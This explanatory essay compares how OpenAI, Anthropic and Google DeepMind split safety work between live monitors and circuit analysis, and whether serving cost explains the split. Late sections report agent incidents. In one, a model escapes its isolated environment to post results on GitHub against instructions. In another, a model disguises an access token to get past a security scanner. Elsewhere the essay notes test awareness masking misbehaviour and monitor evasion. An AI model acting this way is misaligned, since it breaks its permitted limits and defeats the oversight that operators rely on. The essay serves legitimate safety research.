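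OpenAI runs chain-of-thought monitors on its agents, Anthropic screens Claude's traffic with a probe and a larger classifier, and Google runs probes in Gemini. None of the three has reported using attribution graphs on live traffic. All three can be said to deploy monitors only if the term includes probes and classifiers, because the misuse checks at Anthropic and Google don't depend on a chain of thought.

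### How large the products are

Revenue is a rough measure of how much a company depends on its products. The most reliable figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds that $11.56 billion of it came in the second quarter, equivalent to about $46 billion a year.

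Most other figures are run rates, which scale up the revenue of a recent period, often a month, to a full year. Reuters reported Anthropic's run rate in August, and Axios reported OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a similar measure, in September. Both relied on unnamed sources.

| Company | Measure | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing |
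| Anthropic | Run rate, end of July 2026 | Above $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Run rate, mid-August 2026 | Above $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Annual recurring revenue, late September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic's run rate is plausible because its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, but the filing doesn't confirm it because Anthropic left that figure blank. The two OpenAI figures imply growth of up to 75% in under seven weeks, so they may not measure the same thing. So it is unclear which company was larger in the autumn of 2026, but both had very large products.

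Anthropic's business is also closely tied to the number of tokens it serves. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, most of its revenue comes from companies that pay for its models by use. Total revenue is a poor guide for Google because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising.

### OpenAI: monitors now, circuits as a long bet

OpenAI studies circuits, although its deployed safeguards rely on other methods. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an alternative to attribution graphs, which use a transcoder to imitate a model that has already been trained. The researchers instead trained new models to be easier to analyze.

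The researchers used an architecture similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. A weight determines how strongly one neuron affects another, so a zero weight means no connection. Each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model.

The researchers then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part of the model that a task didn't need. One task was to end a string of text in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit uses two neurons in the first layer to detect quotation marks and tell single from double. Attention in a later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

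This circuit still performs the task when the researchers delete the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. Because the circuit is part of the model itself, the explanation also avoids a weakness of attribution graphs, which rely on a transcoder that might reach the same answer by different steps than the model does.

However, the models are much smaller than the ones OpenAI sells, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained. The researchers could only partly explain how a model does a harder task, working out the type of a variable in a program. At a fixed size, making a model sparser made it less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but they cost more.

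Sparse models are also inefficient to train and run. Chips multiply whole tables of numbers at once, so they usually gain little from zeros scattered through a table. OpenAI proposes either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. Its concern here is the compute needed to train and run sparse models rather than to inspect each request.

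OpenAI gives a broader reason for pursuing both methods. It calls reading a chain of thought "immediately useful" but considers it too brittle to rely on entirely, because the text may stop showing why a model acts as it does. Circuit analysis has been less useful so far, and much work remains to get from explaining small mechanisms to explaining complex behaviour. But a full account of a model's computation would depend less on assuming that its written reasoning can be trusted.

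A month later, OpenAI described chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes circuit analysis. It also suggested using its monitorability evaluations to test monitors that read a model's internals, which would let researchers compare them with chain-of-thought monitors on the same cases.

### Anthropic: a large product and a circuit programme

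In research, Anthropic is the clearest exception to the premise. It developed attribution graphs, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for more work of this kind. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described a race between AI's growing abilities and researchers' understanding of how it works.

Amodei worries most that training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Behavioural tests might miss this, and he compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also hopes that seeing inside a model could let researchers block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time.

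Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would reliably find many kinds of problem. A company would scan a model, use training to correct what it found, and scan the model again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. This would be an offline audit, so circuit analysis wouldn't need to be efficient enough to run on every request.

Amodei also gives a commercial reason. Some customers need explanations for an AI system's decisions, and in mortgage lending the law requires them. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in such industries, and urged competitors who didn't want that to invest more. Having a large product can therefore lead a lab to study circuits as well as to run monitors that take little compute.

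Amodei's essay sets a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he expected it to take 5 to 10 years to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

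His practical evidence was an experiment in which one team deliberately introduced a problem into a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows the tools can help an investigation, but some teams may have succeeded without them.

As the head of a company that planned to profit from interpretability, Amodei had an interest in promoting it. But Anthropic also gave away much of the work. It released its circuit-tracing tools the following month, saying it wanted to help other researchers because understanding of AI lagged behind AI's capabilities. It also publishes small, unfinished results, which *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat like preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

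### The joint review of circuit research

Other organisations soon tested Anthropic's method. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the research groups EleutherAI and Decode. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that four teams divided up the testing of eleven types of transcoder.

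The groups reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. For example, Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to 17__, where the missing digits must be above 11. The researchers found some features that favour larger numbers only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and others that favour larger numbers whatever the first year is. Another feature favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The model seems to combine several rough rules instead of comparing the two numbers directly.

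The review also describes a serious limitation of transcoders, which can reproduce a model's answers on individual prompts while hiding the general structure behind them. For example, earlier research suggests that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by a process similar to rotation, but attribution graphs of addition show something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers.

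The collaborators say researchers learned much of what they know by observing models' behaviour. Besides circuits, they suggest reading chains of thought at scale and automating the use of many probes. They consider attribution graphs most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. The review therefore gives little support to the idea that labs must choose between monitors and circuits.

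### Google DeepMind: away from full explanations

Google DeepMind invested heavily in interpretability before reducing its ambitions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. It covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. They noted that the high cost of training a full set had limited such research outside industry. The collection let others avoid much of that cost.

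The team then tested whether the autoencoders were useful for a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a comparison between a linear probe on the model's activations and classifiers that used features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

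They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't seen. Some prompts only looked harmful. For instance, a user might ask the model to put a dangerous request into capital letters, which it can do without providing any dangerous information.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts similar to its training prompts but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

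One possible explanation is that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, so the probe succeeds by combining many others. Another is that the autoencoder fails to learn a concept that the model does represent. The researchers found that a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, which is some evidence that the autoencoder loses relevant information. If transcoders lose the same kind of information, it ends up in the error nodes of attribution graphs.

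The autoencoders did help the researchers find flaws in their data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers corrected these flaws before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe by removing patterns that would have misled it. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify such flaws about as well. That study isn't fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because two of its authors worked on both.

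Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They doubted that related tools, including transcoders, would transform interpretability soon, but still expected these tools to help explain mysterious failures. They also suggested using linear probes to monitor the most advanced models with little compute. Kramár, a co-author, was later first author of the paper on Gemini's cyberattack probes.

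Google DeepMind continued to work on circuits after the March decision. Five months later, it took part in the joint review and contributed a more efficient way to train cross-layer transcoders. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025, the company's interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole models. The team would instead choose practical safety problems and try the simplest methods first, including probes and reading the chain of thought.

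The team gives several reasons. It was disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Sparse autoencoders still had substantial errors. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI would arrive within two to five years.

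Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness, as they later did with Opus 4.6, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector for suppressing it came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers still have to show that such a change isn't a side effect of the intervention.

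Only one of the team's reasons for the change concerns cost. The team saw no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough at the scale of the most advanced systems. This directly challenges OpenAI's sparse models, which had appeared only weeks earlier. The other reasons concern what researchers can learn from circuits, and they would apply however little the graphs cost to produce.

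Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also argued in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that interpretability should be judged by measurable results on tasks connected to safety. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that scientists often can't predict which discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned the later uses of their theories. Another reader replied that most progress comes from a series of modest improvements. A third, who had long doubted the field's ambitions, thought its difficulties had been foreseeable.

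### Comparing the three companies

Google DeepMind's research has moved furthest of the three labs' towards simpler methods, though the company has not ruled out circuit analysis. OpenAI has invested in monitors and circuits at the same time, and Anthropic built a leading circuit programme while its products grew rapidly.

Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, when it published the circuit papers and released the tools. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 14 times as large. Anthropic still used attribution graphs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but they were no longer among its main tools for Claude Mythos Preview. This fits the idea that companies turn to quicker methods as they grow, but the quicker methods may also have become better, or Anthropic may still have used graphs in research it didn't publish.

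Three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Even if ranking them by product revenue gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by circuit research, that would happen by chance one time in six.

No breakdown of researchers by company and method is available, though it would be a better measure than public statements. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. His figure covers the whole field, including universities and people who study probes.

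Author lists are a poor measure of how much effort each lab puts into research. OpenAI's article on sparse circuits lists 6 people, Google DeepMind's report on autoencoders lists 8, and the joint review lists 18 from five organisations, but some may have worked on a project for years and others for a few days. Publication counts would be similarly unreliable, because Anthropic releases small results every month that another company might not publish.

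None of the three companies publishes its spending on each method. A company may describe a circuit study in detail but say little about a monitor, because attackers could use the information to evade it. Published work may therefore overstate circuit analysis's share of safety research. It could also understate that share if researchers abandon unsuccessful circuit projects without reporting them, although Google DeepMind did publish its disappointing results.

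There is less evidence about other large developers. Researchers at Meta took part in the work by Zhao and colleagues on detecting reasoning errors from the shape of attribution graphs, so Meta has supported at least some circuit research. That work doesn't show what Meta runs on its own products, and there is even less basis for comparing xAI's deployment with its research.

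## Whether serving cost explains the preference for monitors

The remaining premise is that labs prefer monitors because of serving cost. A large difference in cost doesn't establish that motive, because a company may have several reasons for the same choice. Researchers' stated reasons for choosing a method can help test the premise, as can cases where a company that cared mainly about serving cost would have acted differently.

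### The argument from cost at its strongest

If a check costs F a year to build and maintain and c for each request, a company with Q requests a year pays

yearly cost = F + Q × c

Checking every request can be very expensive for a large product. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for its customers. A classifier that adds 23.7% to that bill, as Anthropic's did in 2025, would cost the company $2.37 billion a year. A cascade that adds 1% would cost $100 million. Producing an attribution graph for every request would multiply the whole bill by several thousand.

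Cost can also influence a company without anyone mentioning it. No engineer proposes a check that costs thousands of times as much as the answer it checks, so nobody has to reject one as too expensive. Methods cheap enough to protect a product may also attract staff and money, while others stay small research projects. Serving cost could then shape research as well as deployment, even if researchers give other reasons for their choices. Their silence about cost is therefore only weak evidence that it played no part.

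A company has to decide which monitor to run, such as a probe or a language model that reads the chain of thought. It makes a separate decision about how much to rely on monitors of any kind rather than circuit analysis. Serving cost could determine one of these choices and have little effect on the other.

### Choosing among monitors

If serving cost determined the choice, companies would use probes rather than language-model monitors. They have partly done so for misuse of public products. Kramár and colleagues write that they studied probes for Gemini because running a language model on every user request is expensive.

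Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had given the same reason in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A separate classifier added roughly 25% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they wanted to make such safeguards more practical by reusing computation that the guarded model had already done. They tried linear probes and also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

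The researchers trained these detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They then compared the detectors with separate classifiers of several sizes on jailbreaks that included unfamiliar types. The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

| Detector | Compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
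|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The retrained layer was the most accurate of the four, but the moving-average probe made a better first stage when compute was tight. If a cascade passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the guarded model, a first stage that costs 0.1% gives a total of

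0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%

With the retrained layer as the first stage, the total would be 9.25%. For totals below 5%, the moving-average probe was the best option tested. Anthropic later put a linear probe at the front of its production system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* says the purpose was to reduce compute further.

But cost did not override everything else. Anthropic adopted the exchange classifier because it resisted jailbreaks better than the previous design, even though it used 50% more compute, and made the system less expensive only later. A company working to a fixed budget would have had little reason to adopt it. Anthropic acted more like a company that decides how much protection it needs and then looks for the least expensive way to provide it.

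If cost matters, cheaper checks should also spread quickly, and they did. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all reported using classifiers on their models' activations. Low cost is probably a large part of the reason, but these probes also make different mistakes from language models, so a company might add one to improve accuracy even if compute were free.

Serving cost is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. In March 2026, one of the company's strongest models read nearly all of its employees' coding sessions, and several other monitors read them too. As a hypothetical example, three monitors as large as the agent, each reading every session once, would together have used about three times as much compute as the agent. OpenAI used its strongest models because they generally made better monitors.

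One possible reply is that the newest model isn't always the most expensive per token, because companies also make their models more efficient. Another is that employees' sessions are presumably a small part of OpenAI's traffic, so even a high cost per session may be a small sum. When the company extended its monitoring to far more work that summer, it did put activation classifiers, which run on every token the model generates, in front of the language models. That timing is what one would expect if cost mattered.

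The new system also uses a lot of compute by the standards of a misuse classifier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring (quoted by thezvi). Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls the 20% overhead a substantial tax on compute, although it applies only to the monitored work. If that work made up a hypothetical 30% of OpenAI's inference, the overhead on all inference would be 0.30 × 20% = 6%.

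Most of OpenAI's monitoring cost in August came from running language-model monitors on training runs and evaluations, not from serving customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's statement that the 20% figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

Josh Engels, a co-author of the Gemini probe study, offers a more general view, which he describes as personal. He thinks that anyone who needs to classify something should usually use a language model instead of a probe. He lists four situations in which a probe may be better:

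- **Efficiency:** a probe on the served model's own activations is extremely cheap and fast.
- **Safety:** the model's own statements may be untrustworthy, for example when the question is whether it is deceiving someone.
- **Elicitation:** the developer can show what to look for with labelled examples more easily than by writing a prompt.
- **Calibration:** the model has the relevant information but doesn't report accurately how confident it is.

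Only the first concerns cost, and it is a reason to give up the language model. Similarly, OpenAI's interpretability team found in *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders* that asking a language model a question and probing its activations worked better together than either did alone, but the question required extra compute. Among monitors, serving cost therefore explains why companies use probes and cascades, but it does not explain a preference for chain-of-thought monitors, which it makes less attractive.

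### Heavy traffic and circuit research

If serving cost also shaped research, labs with more traffic would do less circuit work. Anthropic built a leading circuit programme as its products grew, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, since it might have done even more circuit research with a smaller product.

Offline audits provide a better one. An audit adds nothing to the cost of a request, so its cost per request is F / Q. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year, another invented figure, on a team of circuit researchers. The team costs half a cent per request at 10 billion requests a year, and a twentieth of a cent at 100 billion. The same growth would make checking every request ten times as expensive in total. A company with heavy traffic should therefore find audits easier to afford.

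Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering whole models, and Anthropic stopped listing attribution graphs among its main tools for inspecting new models. Serving cost can't explain either change, because neither made requests cheaper to serve.

Fixed costs, such as training new autoencoders or transcoders for each model, are a more plausible influence. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train autoencoders, even at some loss of quality, because the up-front cost is high. A fast-growing company may also be reluctant to spare chips for this work when it could use them to serve customers.

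But large companies have accepted greater costs for safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also says securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. A company willing to do this could presumably pay for more circuit analysis if it expected the work to prevent the next incident. Doubts about the method's usefulness seem more likely than cost to have limited its use.

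Serving cost explains why nobody computes a graph for every request, but the labour and the false alarms would still be obstacles without it. If computation were free, it would be easier to study more of the requests that a monitor flags, but the monitor would still have to find them.

### Detecting a problem and explaining it

One rival explanation is that monitors and circuit analysis suit different tasks. Nanda drew this distinction from his team's work on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were useful for generating explanations when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model, but simple probes and steering vectors, like those Anthropic used to suppress test awareness, worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

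Peng, Movva and colleagues use a similar distinction in *Position* to reconcile the conflicting results on autoencoders. They argue that the negative results come from attempts to act on known concepts, and that autoencoders are good at discovering unknown ones.

A check on live traffic has to detect something the company can describe in advance, such as a request for help with a weapon or an agent that deletes files without permission. An explanation becomes useful after someone has noticed a problem. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model might be sabotaging the code, or it might be confused. He thinks people won't respond properly unless researchers can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. Anthropic used its graphs of Claude Opus 4.6 this way, after the model had behaved oddly.

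Detection and explanation are not entirely separate tasks. OpenAI's investigative agent does both by reconstructing a suspicious case from transcripts, without studying circuits. A circuit graph can also lead researchers to an internal signal that a probe then monitors. The tasks remain separate partly because of cost. If a reliable explanation took a second and cost a cent, a company would probably want one with every serious alarm.

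### Simple methods and scarce researchers

Google DeepMind's researchers have explained their change of direction in the most detail, and the main reason they give is usefulness. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a small number of active features. The team says this measure turned out to be hard to interpret, because a perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller error was.

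The team learned more from practical tasks, such as the test in which autoencoder features recognised harmful prompts less well than a linear probe did. It gave autoencoder research lower priority because of results like these. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods did as well as autoencoders for probes that read several tokens, though they did not rule out that autoencoders might be useful for other tasks.

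These results would count against autoencoders even if they cost nothing to run. They are less decisive about attribution graphs, because recognising harmful intent in a prompt is a test of detection, while graphs are meant to show how one internal state leads to another. In the Dallas example, a probe could detect that a model represents Texas, but it couldn't show that this representation led to the answer "Austin".

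*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* objects to the simple methods themselves. It argues that a tool such as a deception probe postpones the work of understanding a model until someone has to validate the tool. A company can train the probe without knowing what deception looks like inside the model, but it then has to find out whether the probe recognises kinds of deception absent from its training examples. This can be difficult. In the results described earlier, a probe threshold that worked on one set of prompts often failed on another. A probe may therefore need expensive testing even if it costs little to run on each request.

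A related explanation is that labs have plenty of chips but few people who can interpret a model's internals. Each graph takes hours to read, which supports this. So does Google DeepMind's advice to the field. The team believes that an additional researcher will usually do more good by working on a measurable safety task than by trying to reverse-engineer a whole network.

Monitors also need people, though, to write policies, label examples and review alarms. Language models have begun to label graphs for a few cents each, but no lab has reported that it now uses graphs on live traffic. Scarce labour is a good reason not to read a million graphs a day, but a weaker reason to choose simple methods over circuits in research. Google DeepMind explains that choice more by its disappointing results than by labour.

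### Readable reasoning became available

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models that write down their reasoning, so it could become important only once such models existed. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the earlier difficulty a "black box" problem because people could see a model's output but often not the process behind it. Reasoning models changed this by producing text that often, though imperfectly, corresponds to their broader reasoning process.

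The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* likewise treats readable reasoning as a new and possibly fragile opportunity. Its endorsers include Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They support investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside existing methods, so they are not asking labs to give up circuit analysis.

The most direct account of OpenAI's choice is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), in which the company's chief scientist calls chain-of-thought monitoring its "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training works. He argues that researchers have to observe what models do because there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it has learned in new situations. Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the reasoning it writes out. If training rewards only the results and not the reasoning, the model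 has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there, and a monitor can follow the part of the model's ability that comes from reasoning.

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look acceptable, and a secondary reason was to make it harder for others to train their own models on the text.

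His essay doesn't mention serving cost. Bowen Baker, also from OpenAI, gives a different reason for using the method in *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, saying it can be highly effective at catching misbehaviour during training and deployment. OpenAI has published its monitoring overhead and written openly about the "monitorability tax", so the omission of cost matters more than it would if the company avoided the subject. In both cases, OpenAI treats cost as a drawback of monitoring, not a reason to choose it.

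The availability of readable reasoning explains why OpenAI adopted this kind of monitor when it did. It doesn't explain why Anthropic and Google rely on probes for misuse, since activations were available long before reasoning models. Readable reasoning may also become a weaker explanation in future. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on the chain of thought less and less, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. This adds to the problems already seen with Astra. OpenAI is trying to train monitors that can use a model's internals as well as its text. This loss of information would matter less if OpenAI had chosen chain-of-thought monitors mainly for their low cost.

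### Safety frameworks and agent incidents

AI companies also have to satisfy their own safety frameworks, in which they set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protection it would then need. Cunningham and colleagues begin with these frameworks. Because future models might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, developers have to keep the risk of deploying them acceptably low. A check on live requests can block a dangerous answer, which a circuit study completed a week later can't do.

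This is a good explanation of why companies have misuse classifiers. But the need to reduce a risk doesn't determine whether a company uses a probe, a language model or both, and that choice can still depend on cost. Companies also write these frameworks themselves and can revise them. A framework can also create demand for offline inspection. For example, Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4.6 relied partly on studies of the model's internals.

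OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how incidents with agents increased the demand for monitoring in 2026. In one incident, an internal model that could work for long periods had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark it was working on told participants to submit theirs publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

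In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that it could no longer judge such a model one action at a time, because each step might look acceptable even when the whole sequence did not. It paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the session as it develops and can stop the session to alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. An attribution graph would have suited this task poorly because each graph explains a single token.

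OpenAI monitors more of its work because of the incidents, but it had already chosen its monitoring method before them. The incidents also don't rule out cost as a factor. OpenAI says it previously concentrated its monitoring on certain uses because it considered them the riskiest, but if monitoring had been free, it would have had little reason to leave other work unmonitored.

### Research convictions

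Companies with similar costs have still made different choices, perhaps partly because their leaders hold different beliefs. Pachocki writes that around 2017 OpenAI came to see computing power as the main driver of AI progress and increasingly organised its research around a few directions that scale well. He compares the study of a model's internal mechanisms to neuroscience, which can explain small parts of a system but cannot fully describe its overall behaviour. Someone who holds both beliefs has good reason to prefer a monitor that improves as models improve.

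Dario Amodei starts from much the same problem, that nobody fully understands how these models work, but he expects research to make their internals far easier to understand. Anthropic has funded circuit analysis on a scale that fits this belief. Serving cost can't explain the difference, because both companies run very large products.

Once a lab has made a decision, however, it is easy to find a conviction that fits it. OpenAI has also funded research on sparse circuits, despite its chief scientist's doubts about complete explanations. Researchers at Google DeepMind changed their approach when the results disappointed them, so their earlier enthusiasm for reverse-engineering did not determine their choice of methods.
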